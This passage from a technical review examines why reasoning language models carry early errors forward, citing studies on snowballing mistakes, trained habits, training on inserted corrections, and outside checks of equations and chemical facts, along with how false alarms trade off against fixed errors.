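| The model follows its own text | Changing the text changes the outcome, and a fresh start removes the effect |
| The model decides early and then defends the decision | The outcome is readable at the start, and later text seldom changes it |
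| Training has left a strong habit | Fresh attempts make the same mistake, even after a correct opening |
| The model has "cognitive inertia" | Certain moments in the hidden state are the best times to turn it |

The first explanation comes from Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that need several steps of work, such as whether 9,677 is prime. The models nearly always answered in the first word and then justified the answer, often falsely. GPT-4, for example, answered that 9,677 was not prime and gave the false factorisation 13 × 745. When asked about their false claims separately, GPT-4 identified 87% of its own as false and ChatGPT 67%. Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing, because one early mistake leads to others that the model would not otherwise make. The recognition rates may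 be somewhat too high, because the correct reply to the checking question is always "No" in the published examples, so a model biased towards answering "No" would score well.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of a model's own text more directly by editing it. Models kept a running total over many turns, and the researchers replaced a chosen share of the earlier totals with wrong ones. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the models made by turn 100. Larger models had the same problem, but models with a reasoning mode did not. The errors were in earlier answers, though, and a reasoning model may be less able to ignore mistakes in the trace it is still writing.

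There is some evidence that models return to a line of reasoning even after marking it as wrong. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* examined failed AIME 2025 traces from distilled DeepSeek models and counted those in which the model did this repeatedly. With ordinary random sampling, the share was 48% for the 1.5B model and 38% for the 7B model. When the models always chose the most likely token, the shares rose to 83% and 52%.

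Two other experiments put answers into the conversation. *Pigeonholing* (2026) gave seven open-weight models a history containing randomly chosen wrong answers to multiple-choice science questions. When the models then answered wrongly, they repeated one of those answers more than 75% of the time, and they were more confident than without the history. Hou and Tang kept one of OLMo's own earlier puzzle solutions in the conversation. The model then gave that solution 15 percentage points more often if the solution had been its first choice, and 33 points more often if it had been an alternative. The model still found the other solutions as reliably as before when Hou and Tang added clues that pointed to them.

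The second explanation has a formal version in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026), where the model draws a hypothesis h₀ from the question q and then writes each token R under its influence:

h₀ ~ P(h | q), then Rₜ ~ P(R | q, h₀, R₁, …, Rₜ₋₁)

The paper calls this hypothesis lock-in. The equations assume that the model commits at the start, so they can't be evidence that it does. The tool-calling probes fit the hypothesis, but the resampled puzzle traces don't, because the model's commitment in them kept growing through much of the reasoning. Early decisions may be common in simple choices and rarer in problems that need working out.

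Evidence for habit comes from problems on which a model makes the same mistake nearly every time. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) put a trick question to an open-weight model 210 times, with different prompts. The right answer was to drive, but the model told the user to walk in 194 cases. With the reasoning mode on, it gave the wrong answer 85% to 100% of the time, depending on the prompt. Starting over doesn't prevent the mistake, so momentum from earlier reasoning can't be the main cause.

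Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, set habit directly against text. Reinforcement learning had made a 1.5-billion-parameter model better overall, but there were 33 competition problems, out of 1,060, that it never solved in 128 attempts although the model it was trained from sometimes did. Yang took nine such problems and started the trained model off with part of a correct solution:

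| Tokens of correct reasoning supplied | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| Up to 128 | 0% |
| 512 | 0.7% |
| 2,048 | 2.3% |
| 4,096 | 17.2% |

Even when its trace contained nearly the whole solution, the model usually returned to a wrong answer. In one trace on a locked problem, it found the key step, wrote "Wait, perhaps another way" and backtracked to its usual mistake. Yang chose problems that the model always failed, so the experiment shows how strong a habit can be, but not how often habit decides the outcome. In a similar case, called answer thrashing, Claude kept writing a memorised 48 after calculating 24.

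### Testing cognitive inertia

*Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) uses an analogy with inertia in physics to explain two behaviours. A model with inertia of motion keeps checking after it has an answer, while one with inertia of direction goes back to solving a familiar type of problem. In an example of the second, a player has to guess the colour of a single card and already knows it is red, so the expected number of correct guesses is 1. The model instead works out the answer for a 52-card deck.

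On its own, this mostly renames the effects of text and habit. The new claim is that a model is easier to turn at moments when its hidden state changes abruptly. Lee and colleagues measured the change at each token relative to the size of the previous hidden state:

change at token t = ‖hₜ − hₜ₋₁‖ / ‖hₜ₋₁‖

Of the 151 spikes in this measure that the researchers read, 73% marked harmless, routine steps such as the start of a calculation, and 27% came with hesitation or repetition. Their system therefore acts only when the hidden state also reverses direction. If the state resembles one from an earlier reversal, the system inserts a sentence saying that the reasoning is looping. Otherwise, it inserts a sentence telling the model to check its new direction.

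On maths problems with an unusual condition added, the insertions raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 48.1% to 54.6% and shortened its traces by 14%. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 70.7% to 77.3% on AIME 2025, an average of two more problems out of 30, but fell slightly on graduate-level science questions.

The inserted sentences seem to help, but that isn't yet evidence for the theory. When Lee and colleagues swapped the two kinds of sentence, the DeepSeek model still scored 53.9% on the altered maths problems, so diagnosing the type of inertia hardly mattered. Their main ablations also don't test the same sentences inserted at random moments, which would be the most useful comparison. "Wait" alone often helps after a planted error, and the inserted sentences also begin with "Wait", so they might help regardless of timing. If random timing worked equally well, there would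 be no need to use the spikes to decide when to insert them.

### When keeping to a line is right

Continuations kept a right answer 98.0% of the time, and recovery from false corrections was quick. We should want both from a reasoning model, because one that abandoned its line of reasoning at every doubt would lose many correct answers.

The claim that long reasoning makes models lose right answers is often based on a graph in which accuracy falls as traces get longer. Zhou and colleagues show that this can happen without any model changing an answer. For example, if three of four unfinished traces have the right answer and two of those three finish, accuracy among the remaining traces drops from 75% to 50%.

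Something similar happened with the 1.5B DeepSeek model. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among its unfinished traces fell by 8.3 percentage points. Mostly correct traces finished and left this group, which lowered its accuracy by 16.8 points, while answer changes within traces raised it by 8.5. Answer changes also raised accuracy on average in the five other models, though all six models are small and were tested only on math problems.

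So as these models kept reasoning, they corrected wrong answers more often than they lost right ones. Stopping each trace at its best checkpoint, which would require knowing the correct answer, would have raised accuracy by only 1.8 points for the 1.5B model and 2.5 points for the 7B model.

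## Training and outside checks that make models turn sooner

A model may continue after an error because it has not detected the error, because it detected the error but did not stop, or because it has no better step to write. Researchers can address one of these causes by changing the model's training or by having another program check its work. If the model then changes course sooner and gets more answers right, that cause was responsible for at least part of the delay.

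### Mistakes followed at once by corrections

People seldom publish a mistake followed by its correction, because they can delete the mistake first. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked whether models fail to correct themselves immediately because they have seen so few examples of such corrections. They trained models from scratch on program-generated word problems, so they knew which steps were right and could insert mistakes anywhere.

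Each step in these solutions names a quantity and then calculates it. The most common mistake is to name a quantity too early, such as starting on the total price in the pencil problem before working out the number of pencils.

The first models were trained only on correct solutions. Right after a model named a quantity, a probe used its hidden state to predict whether that quantity could be calculated yet. The probe was right 99% of the time across all quantities, and it detected about 60% of the cases where the model had named a quantity too early. Even these models therefore often had an error signal before they began calculating the quantity.

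Ye and colleagues then used the probe to trigger retries. Whenever it detected an error, their program deleted the sentence and had the model write it again, up to 10 times per solution. The model had trained on problems that needed at most 15 operations. On problems that needed 23, retries raised accuracy only from 78% to 80%. A perfect detector raised it to 85%, or 87% with up to 50 retries, so missed errors explained only some of the wrong solutions.

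Training on corrections worked better. At the start of each step, the program inserted a wrong quantity with a fixed probability, followed by a special token meaning "go back" and then the right step. It could insert several in a row, so at a probability of 0.5 there was on average one false start for every correct step. The table gives accuracy on the 23-operation problems:

| Probability of an inserted mistake | Question at the end of the problem | Question at the beginning |
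|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 78.3% |
| 0.05 | 83.9% | 78.8% |
| 0.1 | 90.6% | 81.7% |
| 0.2 | 91.6% | 88.3% |
| 0.5 | 93.6% | 94.5% |

Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so those trained on more mistakes trained on fewer problems. The models didn't learn to make mistakes constantly. Those trained with a mistake probability of 0.2 went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, and those trained with a probability of 0.5 went back two to four times.

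In this training data, the delay is almost as short as it can be, because the solution abandons a wrong quantity before calculating it. But the 14-point gain may not come only from faster corrections. Fewer than 0.3 corrections per problem could explain it if most of them succeeded, but a model also learns from the same data which quantities aren't ready, and this could prevent the mistake. A longer version of the paper, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), describes a test with fake mistakes. These were random steps from later in the same solution, and some weren't mistakes. At a probability of 0.1, accuracy was 90.1%, almost the same as with real mistakes.

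### Why later training did less

The longer version also tested whether a model that had learned from correct solutions could learn to correct itself afterwards. Most of these tests used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. The inserted mistakes had a probability of 0.2, and the question came at the end:

| Training | Accuracy, 23 operations |
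|---|---|
| Correct solutions only | 77.7% |
| Then LoRA on corrections, fewest added weights | 63.3% |
| Then LoRA on corrections, most added weights | 78.8% |
| Then all weights trained on corrections | 88.3% |
| Corrections from the start | 91.6% |

A very small adjustment was enough to read the error signal, so Ye and colleagues conclude that detecting errors is easy and correcting them is a separate skill. They suspect that a model must revise its internal computations to find an alternative after a mistake. Their advice to include corrections in the first stage of training is harder to justify. Training all the weights later recovered most of the gain, although it doubled the total training, so the failure may have more to do with LoRA than with timing.

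McKenzie and colleagues found a similar limit when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on examples of self-correction. As the share of these examples rose from 10% to 90%, the model restarted its off-topic responses more often, but the share of restarts that improved the response stayed flat. Steering continued throughout, which may have limited how good any restart could be.

Models can reconsider before anyone trains them to reason, so ordinary training text must contain some corrections, or something that serves the same purpose. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from the company Essential AI, tested 40 partly trained versions of OLMo-2, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on six sets of problems. Each model received a wrong chain of reasoning followed by "Wait," and had to continue. One 32-billion-parameter version that had misread a short program wrote "I think I got it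 wrong" and corrected its answer.

When another model had planted the errors, 231 of the 240 combinations of model and problem set showed at least one such recovery. With the models' own errors, 154 did, but those sets were smaller and contained only questions that every version of the same size had failed. Because a single recovery was enough for a set to count, the trend in accuracy is more informative. Accuracy rose steadily with training, and its correlation with the logarithm of the computing power used averaged 0.76. Every prompt supplied the "Wait,", so these results show that the models could repair some errors once something had stopped them, not that they would have stopped by themselves.

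### Invented errors and a model's own

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* tested whether models only lack examples of stopping, by fine-tuning them on invented mistakes followed by corrections. The tasks were four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku, and the models were Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Gemma 3 1B and Llama-3.2-1B. In a fifth of the training solutions, the researchers chose one to four correct steps and inserted a wrong step and the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" before each. They trained the models on that sentence and the correct step, but not on the wrong step, so that the models wouldn't learn to write the error.

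Accuracy rose by less than five percentage points on multiplication. On Sudoku, it rose by about 10 points for Qwen and Llama but did not rise for Gemma. To find out why, the researchers cut solutions off just after an error and had the trained models continue. Some of the errors were invented, while others came from a version of each model trained only on correct solutions, so they were close to the model's own mistakes.

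| Model and task | Recognised, invented errors | Recognised, own errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Even in the last case, Qwen corrected only 40% of its own errors, compared with 99% of the invented ones. In a quarter of its failures, it repeated the original mistake.

The invented errors were realistic. When the researchers generated 10,000 of them at the point where a model had gone wrong in multiplication, the set included the model's exact error at least 95% of the time. Difficulty of checking doesn't explain the result either, because recognition fell most in Sudoku, where moves are easy to check.

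The most likely explanation is the same as for planted slips. Redoing the step exposes an invented error, but a model that redoes a step it got wrong itself would probably compute the same wrong number again. Prediction theories of speech monitoring have a similar weakness, since a speaker who predicts the wrong word and then says it will notice no mismatch.

Reinforcement learning avoids the problem by letting a model practise on whatever it writes. *BODHI* (2026) placed models in 2,500 dead ends in mazes, where the only useful move was to reverse the last one. Reinforcement learning had made them more likely to turn back than distillation had. But the errors may not need to be the model's own. *DenoiseRL* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to recover from wrong openings, and errors from a weaker model worked better than the models' own errors or random ones. In both methods,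 the model has to find its own way back and earns a reward only if it succeeds, whereas in the fine-tuning experiments it copied a correction someone else had supplied.

A model can also recover from an error without recognising it. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) cut traces from three Qwen3 models just after the first error and had each model continue its own. Qwen3-8B recovered in 63.0% of attempts, and in 88.5% when the prompt included a correct worked solution. But when asked whether a partial trace was correct so far, the models flagged at most 25.5% of the faulty ones, even with the solution in the prompt. They apparently used the solution to work the problem out again. Further training on verified corrections did not improve recovery when the prompt lacked the solution.

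Training models directly to detect errors has worked better. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained models to judge their own solutions. The models then caught and corrected more errors while reasoning and used fewer tokens, whereas training only to solve problems brought marginal gains.

### When training to backtrack doesn't pay

Even successful backtracking uses tokens that a model could have used for a fresh attempt. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, compared backtracking with fresh attempts using the same amount of compute. They trained tiny models from scratch on hard Sudoku puzzles and on CountDown, in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. They trained one model on complete records of a program's search, including its dead ends, and another on correct solutions only. The second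 model made several independent attempts at each puzzle, which counted as solved if any attempt was right.

The backtracking model did better than the other model at Sudoku but worse at CountDown. Qin and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the puzzles, since Sudoku needs a much longer chain of decisions. They also found that the backtracking model trained on CountDown had copied the search program's inefficient order of attempts, while the other model found better routes of its own. The backtracking model had also learned to write out every step, including steps it could have done internally. When the researchers left one step out of the training records, it roughly caught up.

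How soon a model turns back seems to depend on its training data. In Ye and colleagues' training solutions, a wrong step is abandoned as soon as it is identified, whereas a search program turns back only at a dead end, and a model that imitates it will do the same. Making the CountDown model larger did not help, because the search program had solved only 57% of the training puzzles. But reinforcement learning, without any new puzzles, raised the model's accuracy to nearly 70%, and its searches became less like the program's.

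The comparison gives independent attempts one advantage by assuming that the right answer can be identified without extra work, which is true of puzzles but not of most questions people ask.

### Checking equations as the model writes them

An outside check can detect an error and stop the model, leaving it only the repair. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, built a program that reads a model's text as it is written, picks out equations and evaluates both sides. If the values differ, the program deletes everything the model wrote after the equation and adds a message beginning "Wait, the line above is not correct". The message includes the two values but not the correct step. The program intervenes at most three times per problem.

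They tested it on 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics:

| Model | Accuracy without checks | Accuracy with checks | Tokens per answer | Average tokens deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 62.4% | 68.0% | 3,320 → 3,520 | 2.1 |
| Gemma-4-12B-it | 45.2% | 48.2% | 2,579 → 2,748 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 23.4% | 24.8% | 1,753 → 1,877 | 15.6 |

The last column shows how little the models wrote between an error and the interruption. Depending on the model, the program found a false equation in 22% to 72% of the wrong answers, and 21% to 51% of those became correct with checking. Late detection therefore doesn't fully explain the failures, since repair often failed even when the program identified the wrong line almost immediately. Repair failed in much the same way after the inserted statements of low confidence.

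The models gained most on problems they solved only some of the time. Qwen3-30B's accuracy rose by more than eight points on problems it had solved in one to three of four attempts. An early warning therefore seems to help a model use a method it already has. The experiment compared only checked and unchecked answers, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from locating the error and how much from the word "Wait" and another try.

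### Supplying the missing fact

In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) also supplied the correction. Their program checked claims such as molecular formulas against reference databases. When a claim failed, the program gave the model the reference value and had it answer again. They tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B on 528 prompts.

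The models repaired 80% to 97% of the errors that the program flagged, depending on the kind of claim. The share of errors that the program caught varied far more, from 19% to 94%. It caught 82% of the errors in molecular formulas, and the error rate fell from 22% to 4%. It caught 19% of the errors in formation energies, which measure a compound's stability, and the error rate fell only from 31% to 24%.

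To catch more of the wrong energies, the researchers added a second test that flagged an energy if the model gave different values when asked repeatedly. This raised detection to about 95%, but accuracy did not improve. The test supplied no reference value, and only 46% of the flagged answers were right after the model tried again. Some of those may have been right to begin with, since the test also flagged many right values.

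Polat and colleagues' conclusion that detection is the bottleneck and repair is easy holds for their full system only because the flag comes with the answer, which the model just has to copy. The 46% figure is a better measure of what models can repair alone, and it falls within the range for the equation checks. It may be lower than a model would manage in a calculation, because a model that never learned a compound's formation energy can't work it out by trying again.

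Correcting a fact doesn't always correct the final answer. In 52 tasks that required a further step, such as calculating a molar mass from a formula, accuracy was 83% without any checks and 80% when a program checked only the facts. The program corrected wrong facts but often not the results the model had derived from them. When it also checked those results, accuracy rose to 90%.

### Locating the first wrong step

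After detecting a wrong answer, a model still has to work out how far to go back. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, made this easier by having models write one complete thought at a time, each with a marked end. When an answer was wrong, the model identified the first faulty thought. A program then deleted that thought and everything after it, and the model continued from there.

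The eight models tested had 3 to 120 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. With separate thoughts, the models went back far enough to remove the first error in 60% to 80% of cases. With ordinary reasoning, they did so in 30% to 45% of cases, and usually failed because they located the error in a later passage. Going back far enough made a correct answer two to four times as likely. Similarly, DeepSeek-R1 recovered more often after researchers deleted its failed branches.

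The exact difference between the two formats is uncertain because three other models labelled where the first error was, and their labels were less consistent for ordinary reasoning than for separate thoughts. But the gains in accuracy don't depend on those labels. When an outside check identified the wrong answers, the whole procedure raised accuracy by 20% to 40% over ordinary reasoning, and going back through separate thoughts helped more than going back through continuous text.

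### What false alarms cost

Each method speeds up a different part of the process, and a method that makes a model quicker to turn can also make it abandon correct work:

| Method | Step it speeds up | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections in the first stage of training | Stopping and repairing | Few unnecessary steps in correct solutions |
| Fine-tuning on invented errors | Detecting, mainly of invented errors | Not counted |
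| Live equation checks | Detecting and stopping | At least about half of Qwen3-30B's flagged answers would have been right anyway |
| Database checks | All three, if the flag supplies the fact | 107 of 116 flags on one property were wrong |
| Separate thoughts | Repairing, by locating the error | A third of right answers flagged when the model judges itself |

The figure for equation checks can be calculated from the published rates. The program flagged at least 53% of Qwen3-30B's answers. Without checks, 37.6% of the model's answers were wrong, and the program flagged at most 72% of those. So wrong answers make up at most 27 of the 53 percentage points. Some of the other flags may have caught real errors that the model would have fixed on its own. Others were probably mistaken, because the program ignores context and can reject an equation that is true under the problem's assumptions.

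The 107 mistaken flags in materials science concerned band gaps, a property of semiconductors. The models had given correct experimental values, but the check compared them with a database of calculated values, which tend to be too low.

*When Does In-Context Search Help?* gives a mathematical reason to accept some false alarms. In its theory, a model makes repeated attempts and avoids steps it flagged as errors in earlier ones. The upper bound on the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with how far the flagged step is past the first error, but only linearly with the number of times the model flags a correct step. For example, if each step has two possible continuations, flagging a step three places too late could leave 2³ = 8 routes to rule out one by one. However, the theory assumes that the search ends as soon as the model reaches a correct answer, so a false alarm can waste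 an attempt but can't spoil a finished answer.

In practice, a false alarm can spoil one. Polat and colleagues write the error rate after correction as:

new error rate = e · (1 − d · r) + (1 − e) · f · b

Here e is the original error rate, d is the share of errors detected, r is the share of detected errors that are repaired, f is the share of right answers flagged, and b is the share of flagged right answers that the model then gets wrong. For molecular formulas, the first term, e(1 − dr), is 0.22 × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97) = 0.045. This is close to the observed error rate of 4%, so false alarms did little harm.

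The repeated-question test for formation energies was much riskier because it flagged 94% of the right values from Claude Sonnet 5. As a rough illustration, with an overall error rate of 31%, detection of 95% and repair of 46%, the gain is 0.31 × 0.95 × 0.46 = 0.135. The loss is 0.69 × 0.94 × b, or 0.649b, where b is the share of reconsidered right answers that the model spoils. The gain would disappear if b reached 21%.

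Samanta and colleagues measured this trade-off when the models had to judge their own answers:

| When the model reworks an answer | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check finds it wrong | 68.3% | 33.1% | 6.2% | 10.9% |
| Any of nine checks does | 94.6% | 69.1% | 8.1% | 21.4% |
| All nine checks do | 34.7% | 5.4% | 3.5% | 6.0% |

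Stricter rules spoiled fewer right answers but also fixed fewer wrong ones, and every rule spoiled a larger share of the right answers than it fixed of the wrong ones. Most of the spoiling happened when the model judged its answer wrong but couldn't find a faulty step, or when it ran out of attempts before reaching an answer it accepted. When Samanta and colleagues had the system return to the original answer in those cases, self-correction fixed more answers than it spoiled.
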